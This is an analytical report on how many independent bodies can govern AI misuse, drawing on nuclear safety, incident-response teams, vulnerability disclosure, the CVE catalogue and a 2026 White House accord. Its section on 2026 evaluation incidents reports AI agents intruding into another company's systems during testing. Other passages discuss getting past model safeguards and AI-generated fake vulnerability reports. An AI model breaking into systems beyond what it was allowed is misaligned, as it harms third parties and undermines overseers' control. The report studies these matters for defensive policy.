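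Short makes a similar complaint about fairness and warns that some damage may cross a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. He also doubts that companies' short-term interests lead to trial and error that makes anyone safer.

None of this refutes Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses. Testing safeguards is one way to follow it, since a tester who gets past them exposes the provider's error without hurting anyone. Whether many centres can learn about rare misuse depends on how well these harmless failures can substitute for disasters as lessons.

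### Learning from events that almost happened

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations try to learn from very few events by interpreting fragments of history. They saw a tension between agreeing on what an event meant and being right about it, and warned that the methods they observed guarantee neither. A group of AI companies could agree on one explanation of an attack because it was convenient for all of them.

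Centres can learn more from rare disasters by studying each one closely. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends treating a single accident or hazard as a detailed story instead of one data point. An investigator who reconstructs a crash minute by minute may find a misleading instrument, a tired crew and an unclear instruction, each of which other airlines can check for. This only helps if people remember the story. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) think event analysis has delivered only some of its promised benefits, and point out that NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia* for reasons reminiscent of its own earlier *Challenger* disaster.

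Another way is to collect near misses, which are events that could have become disasters but did not. Commercial aviation relies on them because it has so few accidents left to study. In a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer notes that commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, modern airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected roughly 1.25 million confidential reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1976.

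Airlines learn less from near misses than they could. *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (Claims Journal, 2016) describes a study of 64 American carriers from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and colleagues at Georgetown. Airlines became safer after accidents, including those at other airlines, which is good evidence for the polycentric claim. They also learned from near misses when the danger was obvious, but not when it was less clear, although Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights.

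According to Georgetown University's account of the study, people learn from a near miss only if it fits a category they recognise and they know that category has caused accidents before. Otherwise, a risky habit that never seems to hurt anyone becomes normal. The researchers' example is Southwest Flight 1455, which crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000.

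Rare misuse fails the second condition almost by definition, because a kind of attack that has never happened has no record of causing disasters. Near misses are also less likely to be reported in misuse than in aviation. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* defines a near-miss error as an unintentional deviation that turned out to do no harm. A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway knows what happened, doesn't want to repeat it and can file a report. In misuse, the person who knows most about the near miss was planning the attack and has little reason to report it.

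An AI provider often can't tell whether it has had a near miss. If a model refuses a question about a dangerous virus, the customer may have been a terrorist or a student writing an essay. The number of blocked requests is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks the provider has prevented.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry is the most encouraging case, because its operators did most of their learning from a single accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. (In a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April, Wildavsky (1979, *Trial Without Error*) denied that the breakdown invalidated his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".) A panel appointed by President Carter recommended a new industry body, and the operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO.

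INPO inspects every nuclear plant in the country, partly with staff from other plants. These visitors may spot flaws that the plant's own employees have stopped noticing, and they take good ideas back to their own plants, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. INPO also grades the plants, and once a year it shows the industry's chief executives a ranking from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The grade affects what a plant pays for insurance. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to *Nuclear the example for safety culture* from the industry outlet World Nuclear News.

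According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, some member operators challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. INPO can now take a complaint as far as a company's board.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe this transformation. The operators were hostages because an accident at one company's plant could put the others out of business, so each had a reason to care about the worst plant in the country.

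Safety did improve, on measures that give much more information than meltdowns do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, reports that American reactors had about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and that the average number had fallen nearly ten-fold by 2007. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) estimated that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially after Three Mile Island. They explain that this measure matters because most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown of the reactor, which puts extreme stress on the equipment and so makes a serious accident more likely.

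It is harder to say who deserves the credit. David and colleagues say the Commission, not INPO, led the safety efforts. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently intensified federal safety regulation. INPO and the stricter regime arrived together, so we can't tell from a fall in shutdowns how much each contributed. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify faults at individual plants, and argues that the safety culture declined after Congress turned against regulation in the 1990s.

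Admirers of INPO tend to agree that it works alongside a regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil companies. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The commission also noted that oil companies might need an exemption from competition law, a difficulty AI companies share.

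Learning across borders has gone less well. Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (2012) found that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all had precursors, often at another plant or in another country. For example, floodwater entered the Blayais plant in France in 1999, without causing a release of radioactivity, twelve years before a tsunami overwhelmed Fukushima. People had foreseen the possibility of such a wave there and disregarded it.

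Blandford and May also noticed that better operating procedures, which made plants more efficient, spread more readily among operators than flood defences and other measures that cost money immediately to avoid an uncertain disaster. This weakens the last step of the polycentric argument, because centres copy measures with visible benefits, and the benefit of protection against an event that may never occur is hard to see.

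INPO's practices suggest what AI companies would need to do better. Its inspectors visit every nuclear plant, including the worst, and keep the grades private but publish results about procedures. A similar balance would suit AI, where a full public account of a failed safeguard could help someone else misuse a model. But AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear power, because an inspectorate would need to cover small hosts and resellers as well as famous laboratories, and thousands of people run models at home.

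### The AI evaluation incidents of 2026

AI companies had their own warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This was a system failure, not misuse, and it was somewhat worse than a near miss because the agents got into another company's systems. It tests whether one centre's failure makes the others look for the same fault.

Anthropic searched and found three intrusions by its own models in records it already had. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that a competitor's trouble prompted the search. A developer with no competitors would have had no such prompt. In this case, the third step of Ostrom's argument worked fast enough to be useful.

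The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The danger was obvious and the victim well known, and airlines also learn from events of this kind. A less obvious failure, such as an agent trying to get into a few systems and being blocked, might not have prompted a search. Anthropic also had complete records of its own tests. To search for misuse in the same way, a provider would have to read its customers' conversations, which it may have promised not to keep.

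The two companies had also earned the highest scores for keeping their promises to the White House, so the episode shows careful firms learning from each other. Defence against misuse depends more on whether careless firms also learn. Official channels played a smaller part than one would hope, since the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

Finding a fault in old records is also easier than agreeing on a better rule. To complete Ostrom's fourth step after these incidents, companies would have to change how they isolate their tests, compare the results and adopt what worked. Another breach would show that some change had failed, but a year without one would be little evidence of success, for the reasons in the calculation above.

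### Do substitutes for disasters teach the wrong lesson?

An organisation can become very good at collecting reports of near misses without becoming safer. Britain's National Health Service set up a national incident reporting system in 2003 and received over 4 million reports, more than three times as many as the American aviation system. Yet *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* finds little evidence from long-term studies that care became safer.

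AI misuse also differs from flooding because attackers adapt to safeguards. A provider may improve its score on last year's tests by blocking the methods attackers used then, but attackers will switch to different ones. Ten companies with excellent results on the same tests could therefore be no safer than ten companies with no results, and more complacent.

The best reply is to choose substitutes that can lead to the disaster. Emergency shutdowns, for example, are informative because they strain the reactor. Nuclear engineers extended this idea with probabilistic risk assessment, which they use to work out what can go wrong, how likely each failure is and what would follow, as UCLA Anderson Review explains. Some operators used the method as early as 1975, and the regulator began requiring systematic assessments in 1988. Engineers can draw on many past pump and valve failures even when they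 may never have seen a particular meltdown.

The same approach can make a rare attack easier to study. Three independent controls in sequence, each with a 10 percent failure rate, let a misuser through once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who attacked only the full sequence would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be confident that the rate was no higher than that. Testing each control 100 times would take 300 tests and estimate each failure rate to within about 6 percentage points. Providers could compare their results for each control and copy the best version.

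Testing each control separately would not show whether the controls fail together, so testers also need to run some attempts through the whole route and record which controls miss the same request. These tests will still cover only the routes the testers have thought of.

Tests of the weakest centres are especially valuable. The MIT researchers used test orders to show how weak DNA screening was without hurting anyone, something nobody had learned from decades without an attack. If someone repeated the exercise every year, suppliers could see whose screening had improved and copy it, much as the visiting cities could look at London's traffic. Software companies already get this sort of feedback constantly, because people keep finding flaws in their products.

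A supplier learns from failing such a test only if it finds out and has a reason to act. Better screening costs money and annoys customers, so it is more like flood defences than efficient operating procedures. INPO could threaten a careless plant with a bad ranking, a higher insurance bill and a call to its board, and a federal regulator backed it. The DNA suppliers that filled the test orders faced no comparable pressure.

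## What do emergency response teams and vulnerability disclosure show?

The software industry has established ways of reporting and fixing flaws that outsiders find in its products. People built these arrangements piecemeal from 1988 onward. They are the closest working example of many centres defending against deliberate attackers.

### From one response team to hundreds

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). Nobody was responsible for organising a response. Two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to check fixes and spread them across the network. They agreed afterwards that they never wanted to do this again, and sent the head of the agency a confidential memo recommending a "National Computer Infection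 Action Team" staffed around the clock, as Communications of the ACM recounts. Twelve days after the worm struck, DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team in Pittsburgh.

CERT became a general term for a group that handles security incidents for a defined set of users, such as a country's government or a company's customers. One team in Pittsburgh could not serve everyone, because a bank and a navy run different machines, follow different rules and do not want to tell the same outsiders about their break-ins. More teams therefore formed, each with its own funders and users. In October 1989, a second worm, WANK, spread through a network that NASA used, and the teams found it hard to coordinate.

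Some of them responded by forming the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, which has no power to command its members. Applicants need two sponsors from existing teams and a site visit, according to slides from FIRST, which had 387 teams in 83 countries at the time. By 2026 it had more than 837 teams in 115 countries, SecurityBrief UK reports. Much like the mutual aid agreements between American police departments, FIRST lets a team call on others it already knows. Sponsorship makes trust between teams possible, but it also makes it harder for a team that nobody knows to join.

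### How a flaw gets from discovery to patch

Response teams deal with attacks under way. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is meant to remove the flaws that attackers use. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and it is published after an agreed time. This gives them time to write a patch and a reason to hurry.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a serious case in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that billions of devices use. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, found a flaw that would let an attacker forge security certificates, so that a fake bank website would look genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it. A flaw that Anthropic's models find normally passes through these steps:

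1. Anthropic decides which of the model's candidate flaws to pursue, giving priority to those that look most serious.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report. Anthropic sometimes skips this check, for instance when maintainers ask for raw findings.
3. The maintainers, who look after the software, decide whether the flaw is worth fixing, how to fix it and when to release the patch.
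4. A numbering authority gives the flaw a public identifier if it is to have one. The maintainers decide whether to publish a security advisory.
5. Users decide whether to install the patch.
6. Anthropic publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

Hardly anyone in this chain can order anyone else to act. Anthropic cannot make a volunteer write a patch, and the volunteer cannot make a hospital install it. The finder's main leverage is threatening to publish the vulnerability, which works because maintainers and their users want a patch before attackers learn the details.

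Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a finder has found the flaws it claims. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the finding's text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether the text has changed. AI providers could use the same method to commit to a record of failed safeguards without showing misusers how to get around those safeguards.

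### One catalogue, many numbering authorities

The wolfSSL flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5194 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw one name. Without the catalogue, a software company, a virus scanner and a government warning might use three names for the same flaw, and an administrator would struggle to tell whether she had already fixed it.

SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) describes the layers of the CVE programme. Hundreds of CVE numbering authorities, many of them software companies, assign identifiers within an agreed scope, usually their own products. Bodies called Roots oversee groups of these authorities, and "authorities of last resort" handle flaws that fall outside everyone else's scope. All of them rely on a shared service for reserving identifiers and publishing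 records. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs that service, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

This is close to what Elinor Ostrom meant by nested enterprises. It also divides work as her police studies would suggest, since a company knows its own code best and a common register is a costly shared facility. The arrangement has coped with a 263 percent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025, and the catalogue gained more than 67,000 entries between January and 18 September 2026.

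But a shared core spreads bad entries as efficiently as good ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that JFrog, a software security company, found that an AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from a single online repository. The invented flaws still reached the US government's official vulnerability database.

### Conficker, 2009

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a few weeks after Microsoft had released a patch that would have stopped it. One security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch the following January. Each day, the worm generated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions, so its author could take control of the infected machines by registering just one.

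Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists of domain names, which let them register the names first. It was harder to get the cooperation they also needed from Microsoft, competing antivirus companies, and the firms that ran .com and other domains. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, waived its registration fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Georgia Tech stored the data because rival companies accepted it as neutral. China's registry agreed to block its share of the names sooner than the group had expected.

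The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under 116 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The defenders, now calling themselves the Conficker Working Group, had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to help. Most agreed, and on 1 April 2009, the day the new lists took effect, the group blocked every name.

It had taken on a weakest-link problem. Suppose the group made a mistake with one name in 100,000. With 250 names a day, it would miss one about every 400 days, but with 50,000 it would miss one every other day. (The new version partly made up for this, because each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. A single missed name would reach about 1 percent of them in a day.)

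*Conficker Working Group* (The Rendon Group, 2011), commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the group's members. All but one considered the effort a success, or a qualified one, at preventing a major attack. They were much more critical of the effort to clean up infected computers, using phrases like "absolute failure". At least five million computers remained infected. Nobody identified the worm's author. In March, the group also failed to register a few of the domain names (two in one part of the report, three in another), and the worm's author used the lapse to update more machines.

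There is some reason to doubt the claim to have prevented a major attack. The new version of the worm could also pass updates directly between infected computers, without using a domain name. The author used this method on 8 April, and for a month the worm installed other malicious software, including fake security warnings. Blocking domain names therefore can't fully explain why he did nothing worse. He may have lost interest or been frightened off by the attention.

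Members thought the informal structure had helped because deciding by consensus kept competitors involved, and the group could change its methods as fast as the worm changed. But, as one member put it, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Many had full-time jobs and did this work at night. The mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some suspected that the worm's author was reading it. Looking back, members wanted a proper leadership team and two or three paid staff to keep track of the details.

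They disagreed about whether they had wanted more from government. One described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although federal money had paid for some of the research analyzing the worm. Route Fifty (2011) drew a similar conclusion from the report, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that a state will take charge in an emergency.

### The CVE contract, 2025

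Conficker was a test of whether independent bodies could improvise a defence together. The CVE programme faced a more routine test in April 2025, when it was unclear whether a contract would be renewed.

On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that its funding to run CVE would lapse the next day. It would then add no new entries, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Security companies, governments and software makers worldwide relied on the catalogue, and most had about a day's notice of the problem. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026.

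CISA disputes that money was the problem. Hartman wrote in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there was "no funding issue", only a "contract administration issue" that the agency resolved in time. If he is right, the episode is hardly more reassuring, because an administrative problem alone could have stopped the catalogue without anyone deciding to end it.

Hundreds of organisations could assign numbers, but they all depended on a single agreement between one agency and one contractor. Counting the organisations would have made the programme look very robust, but adding more would not have protected it from a failure of the service they shared. If that service has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the catalogue is at most 99 percent reliable, whether there are ten numbering authorities or a thousand.

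The Stack reported that the scare quickly led a member of the CVE board to announce a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's response centre to launch a decentralised numbering scheme. Either a second organisation able to run the same catalogue or a second catalogue would protect against losing MITRE. But a second catalogue has its own numbers, so if both stay in use, people may go back to having two names for one flaw, which is the problem CVE exists to solve.

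In March 2026, CISA and MITRE were reported to have renegotiated the CVE contract so that it is no longer close to expiring. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the programme appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to a daily.dev summary of the article, the contract remains opaque even to CVE board members. Funding therefore looks safer, but the programme still has one sponsor and one operator.

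In September, CISA published a framework for improving the catalogue's quality and governance. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck welcomed it but told IT Pro, in *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, that it set no measurable targets, such as an acceptable error rate or a deadline for assigning a number. In November, critics were still calling the programme a single point of failure, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*.

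### Reporting flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar system for flaws in AI models. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Providers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against people who keep to the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company.

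The coordination centre matters because different providers' safeguards often share a weakness. A researcher who discovers one has to find the right contact at each company and may be breaking the terms of service just by testing. Providers already exchange warnings about abusive customers, but a flaw report is easier to share widely because sharing one doesn't involve accusing anyone.

Fixing the flaw is harder in an AI model than in ordinary software. The wolfSSL maintainers could find the faulty code and replace it. Whether a model answers a dangerous question depends on parameters throughout the model, so a provider can train it to refuse one phrasing and leave a close variant working. The provider can also put a filter in front of the model, but the filter can miss close variants too. A report marked "fixed" would therefore be less reliable for an AI model than for a cryptography library,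 and somebody would have to keep testing the model.

### Can maintainers keep up with AI?

AI models also find flaws in ordinary software, and in 2026 they found so many that they strained the whole disclosure system. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures for Anthropic's search of open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse) as they stood in May. Anthropic (2026) gives them for November:

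| Flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released about 23 patches a week. The share of reports they had acknowledged fell from 91 to 71 percent. Some of the delay is normal because recent reports were still inside the 90-day window in November, but that doesn't explain the delay for older reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later.

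These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some flaws are not worth fixing. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. The model's severity ratings also tend to be too high. Of eight flaws with CVE numbers that it had rated critical by May, only one kept that rating after review. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain open, but a company can still explain how it arrives at its figures.

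The maintainers describe being under strain, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. OpenSSL, another widely used cryptography library, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Only about one in ten reports led to a CVE entry, but the team still had to investigate the rest, as it explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Google stopped accepting new reports to its open-source reward scheme in October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

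Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. American police agencies avoided such duplication because each could see where the others patrolled. People who report flaws in private can't see each other's reports, so if they all use the same tools, a tenth searcher may add more to the list's workload than to what is known about the flaws.

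Several companies and the US government have tried to reduce maintainers' work. GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anthropic released a free scanner that sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The US government began building a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, and companies announced at least five coalitions within two months. It is too early to say whether these efforts will reduce maintainers' work or add to it by giving them more organisations to answer.

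Funding is an older problem, since nearly every company uses open-source software but few pay for its upkeep. Maintenance, like other public goods, therefore has too few contributors. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning that AI coding tools are adding review work to projects that already lack reliable funding. Scarce experts still have to assess possible flaws, even though searching for them has become much easier.

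Attackers have the same tools. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which weakens the period of secrecy that disclosure depends on. A change to a project's public code may be enough of a clue. Anthropic built a working attack from a known Linux flaw in less than a day, for under $2,000. At that speed, waiting 45 days after a patch to publish the details protects far fewer people than it used to.

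### Repairing DNA-screening software

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how a team led by Microsoft researchers used coordinated disclosure for a weakness in a biological safeguard. DNA suppliers use software to compare customers' orders with known dangerous sequences. The team showed that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some of this software no longer recognised them. They worked only on computers, without making the proteins.

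Much as a security researcher would, they then told the software's developers privately, helped them prepare a fix, and published only after suppliers had been able to install it. The updated tools caught about 97 percent of the rewritten sequences that seemed most likely to work. The researchers departed from usual practice by withholding the most sensitive material and having an independent biosecurity organisation decide who could see it.

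This is good evidence that many centres can repair a shared safeguard before anyone is known to have exploited the flaw. One outside team found the problem, a handful of developers fixed it and a few trusted bodies kept it confidential. But the repair has no effect at a supplier that doesn't screen its orders or ignores the results, which is a serious limit because many suppliers filled the MIT group's test orders.

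### Where the cyber model stops working

Cyber defenders deal with tens of thousands of new flaws a year, so researchers can see which kinds of report lead to patches and which organisations are slow, without having to rely on data from a few rare disasters. One centre's work can also protect the others, because once a maintainer has fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, everyone who uses it can get the fix for free.

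Vulnerability disclosure depends on the people who run the software wanting the patch. A bank installs it because the bank would be the victim of an attack. With an open-weight model, the people who most need to install a safer version are those who misuse the model, but they will keep the old version, and the developer cannot take it away. Even willing users were slow to install Microsoft's free patch against Conficker.

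Publication is also riskier when a patch can't remove the danger. Disclosing a software flaw becomes less dangerous as people install the patch, so a deadline does limited harm. But a method for removing an open-weight model's refusals keeps working on existing copies, so a 90-day deadline would only set the date on which everyone learns it. The same is true of knowledge about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The Microsoft team was right to restrict its details indefinitely, although doing so removed some of the pressure that makes slow maintainers act.

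There is also no patch for a person who has already caught a disease. Vaccines and treatments can limit an outbreak, but they don't undo the first deaths. Coordinated disclosure can still help repair the defences between a misuser and the harm, such as a provider's filters, a supplier's screening software and a hospital's computers, because someone who wants each defence to work can still change it.

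## Who can coordinate many centres without replacing them?

Coordinated disclosure helps defenders who want to repair their safeguards, but someone else has to deal with those who don't. In the Ostroms' theory, a wider body does this while leaving most decisions to smaller ones. Elinor Ostrom called these layered arrangements nested enterprises. West Basin, a groundwater basin in Los Angeles County, is a good example because each layer has a narrow job.

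### The layers of a groundwater basin

Ostrom describes most of these bodies in *Governing the Commons*:

| Layer | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Each water producer | When to pump within its share, how to use the water, and whether to sell or lease part of the share |
| The state's Department of Water Resources, as "watermaster" | Who has pumped how much each year |
| The court | How large each share is, and what happens to anyone who exceeds it |
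| The replenishment district | How much to charge for each unit pumped, and how much water to put back underground |
| The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California | How much imported water to sell to local districts, and at what price |

West Basin gets much of its fresh water underground from Central Basin, its inland neighbour. West Basin's producers could cut their own pumping, but they had no authority over producers in Central Basin. They needed a body that covered both basins, and in 1959 voters created the replenishment district.

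Part of the problem's cause lay outside West Basin's boundary, so a higher-level body, the replenishment district, took over only that part. The district can charge a city for pumping, but it does not run the city's wells or decide whom the city supplies. The older bodies kept their existing responsibilities.

### Steering without command

One term political scientists use for what the upper layers do is metagovernance, which means steering self-governing bodies by setting the framework they work within, without doing their work for them. The sociologist Bob Jessop developed the idea in the 1990s, partly to explain why governments stayed important while networks of companies, agencies and charities took over much of what governments had done.

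*Making Governance Networks Effective and Democratic through Metagovernance* (Sørensen and Torfing, 2009) describes four ways to coordinate many centres without replacing them. For a committee on AI safeguards, a government could choose the members (network design) and set the goal, budget and legal limits (framing). It could also calm disputes and pay the travel costs of small firms (management), or send an official to argue for a particular rule (participation). Officials can do the first two from a distance, but the other two require them to work directly with the committee.

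Orchestration is narrower. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use the term for a body that lacks control over the people it wants to influence and works through a willing intermediary. In *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), they and two colleagues distinguish it from three other ways to govern:

| | With binding control | Without binding control |
|---|---|---|
| **Directly** | Hierarchy, or command | Collaboration |
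| **Through an intermediary** | Delegation | Orchestration |

The United Nations Environment Programme, for instance, can't order a pension fund to consider pollution when it invests. Instead, it helped bring together large investors, who wrote the Principles for Responsible Investment. Other funds then adopted them.

An orchestrator needs an intermediary that already shares its goal. It can offer money, expertise or its endorsement, but if the intermediary refuses to cooperate, it can only withdraw that support, whereas a regulator with the power to command can impose a fine. A metagovernor may have legal powers in reserve, and people often cooperate voluntarily because they expect a law if they don't. Jessop warned that metagovernance can fail too, so putting a coordinator above a group of struggling centres does not guarantee success.

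### What a coordinator has to do

A coordinator for AI safeguards has four main tasks, and they need different powers.

**Setting a minimum standard** requires power over providers that would rather not meet it. Suppose that meeting the standard costs provider *i* an amount *c*ᵢ and brings it benefits *b*ᵢ, such as a better reputation. If an inspector catches a violation with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, a self-interested provider complies when:

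$$b_i + qF \ge c_i$$

A voluntary standard has no fine, so it attracts providers whose benefits from complying already exceed their costs. A careless host might have to spend $2 million to comply and gain only $500,000. If it had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be $15 million to make complying worthwhile, which may be more than the company is worth. If the chance were 50 percent, a $3 million fine would be enough. The power to inspect can therefore matter as much as the power to fine, especially for small firms.

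Sharing information between centres depends more on trust. The American aviation reporting system works partly because NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, while a different agency regulates the airlines. A pilot can admit a mistake without telling the regulator who made it. Trust is not enough when a report could ruin a company, so companies probably need a legal duty to report the most serious incidents.

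Settling conflicts requires a decision-maker whom both sides have accepted in advance, or a court with authority over both. Either one must also have some independence from the stronger party.

**Acting when a centre fails** requires the most power, because someone has to be able to restrict a model or suspend a service, sometimes before all the evidence is in. A coordinator with this power can also do the most damage by mistake.

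### Coordinators without legal power

Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who study the law and ethics of new technologies, proposed governance coordination committees in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015). Agencies, companies and professional societies were producing rules for emerging technologies, but nobody was responsible for looking at them as a whole. A committee would track these efforts, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring the parties together to fix them, without writing regulations itself.

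Such a committee could help address misuse. For example, it might notice that no rule covers companies that host other people's models, or that two DNA suppliers reject different sequences. But it could only persuade a careless host to improve, not force it to. Marchant and Wallach recognised that the committee would also need money, credible leaders and a good answer to anyone who questioned its authority.

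The international network of AI safety institutes already carries technical information between governments. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. In 2025 it took a new name that emphasizes measurement and evaluation. Several institutes test the same model, sometimes in different languages, and compare results, which can expose a bad test before every government adopts it. However, the network can't make a developer submit a model, and China is not a member.

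Standards bodies can write a common minimum. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for handling risks, but not that its model will refuse to help with a weapon. Standards are usually voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them. Under European law, a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

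### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump signed with six AI companies on 29 September 2026 is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly, establish safety standards and put four layers of control in place:

1. Controls during training and deployment that monitor for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
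2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them.
3. Outside auditors who assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members who review the audits and enforce repairs.

These layers run in sequence, which is sensible if the auditors do more than repeat the internal team's work. But every layer operates inside a single company. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the wider industry. If a signatory's board ignores a bad audit, the accord gives nobody else the power to step in. It also places no obligations on a careless host that hasn't signed.

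On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Clayton said that the first meeting, in mid-October, set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force also asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas, including biosecurity. Its reported charter includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan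 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A duty to report bypass attempts would be more directly useful against misuse than anything in the accord, but for now it is only a subject for study.

The force has no obvious power of its own over a provider, but some of its members do. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, leads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and never commissions one could conceivably face such a charge. That would give the accord some indirect legal backing, although nobody has tested this yet.

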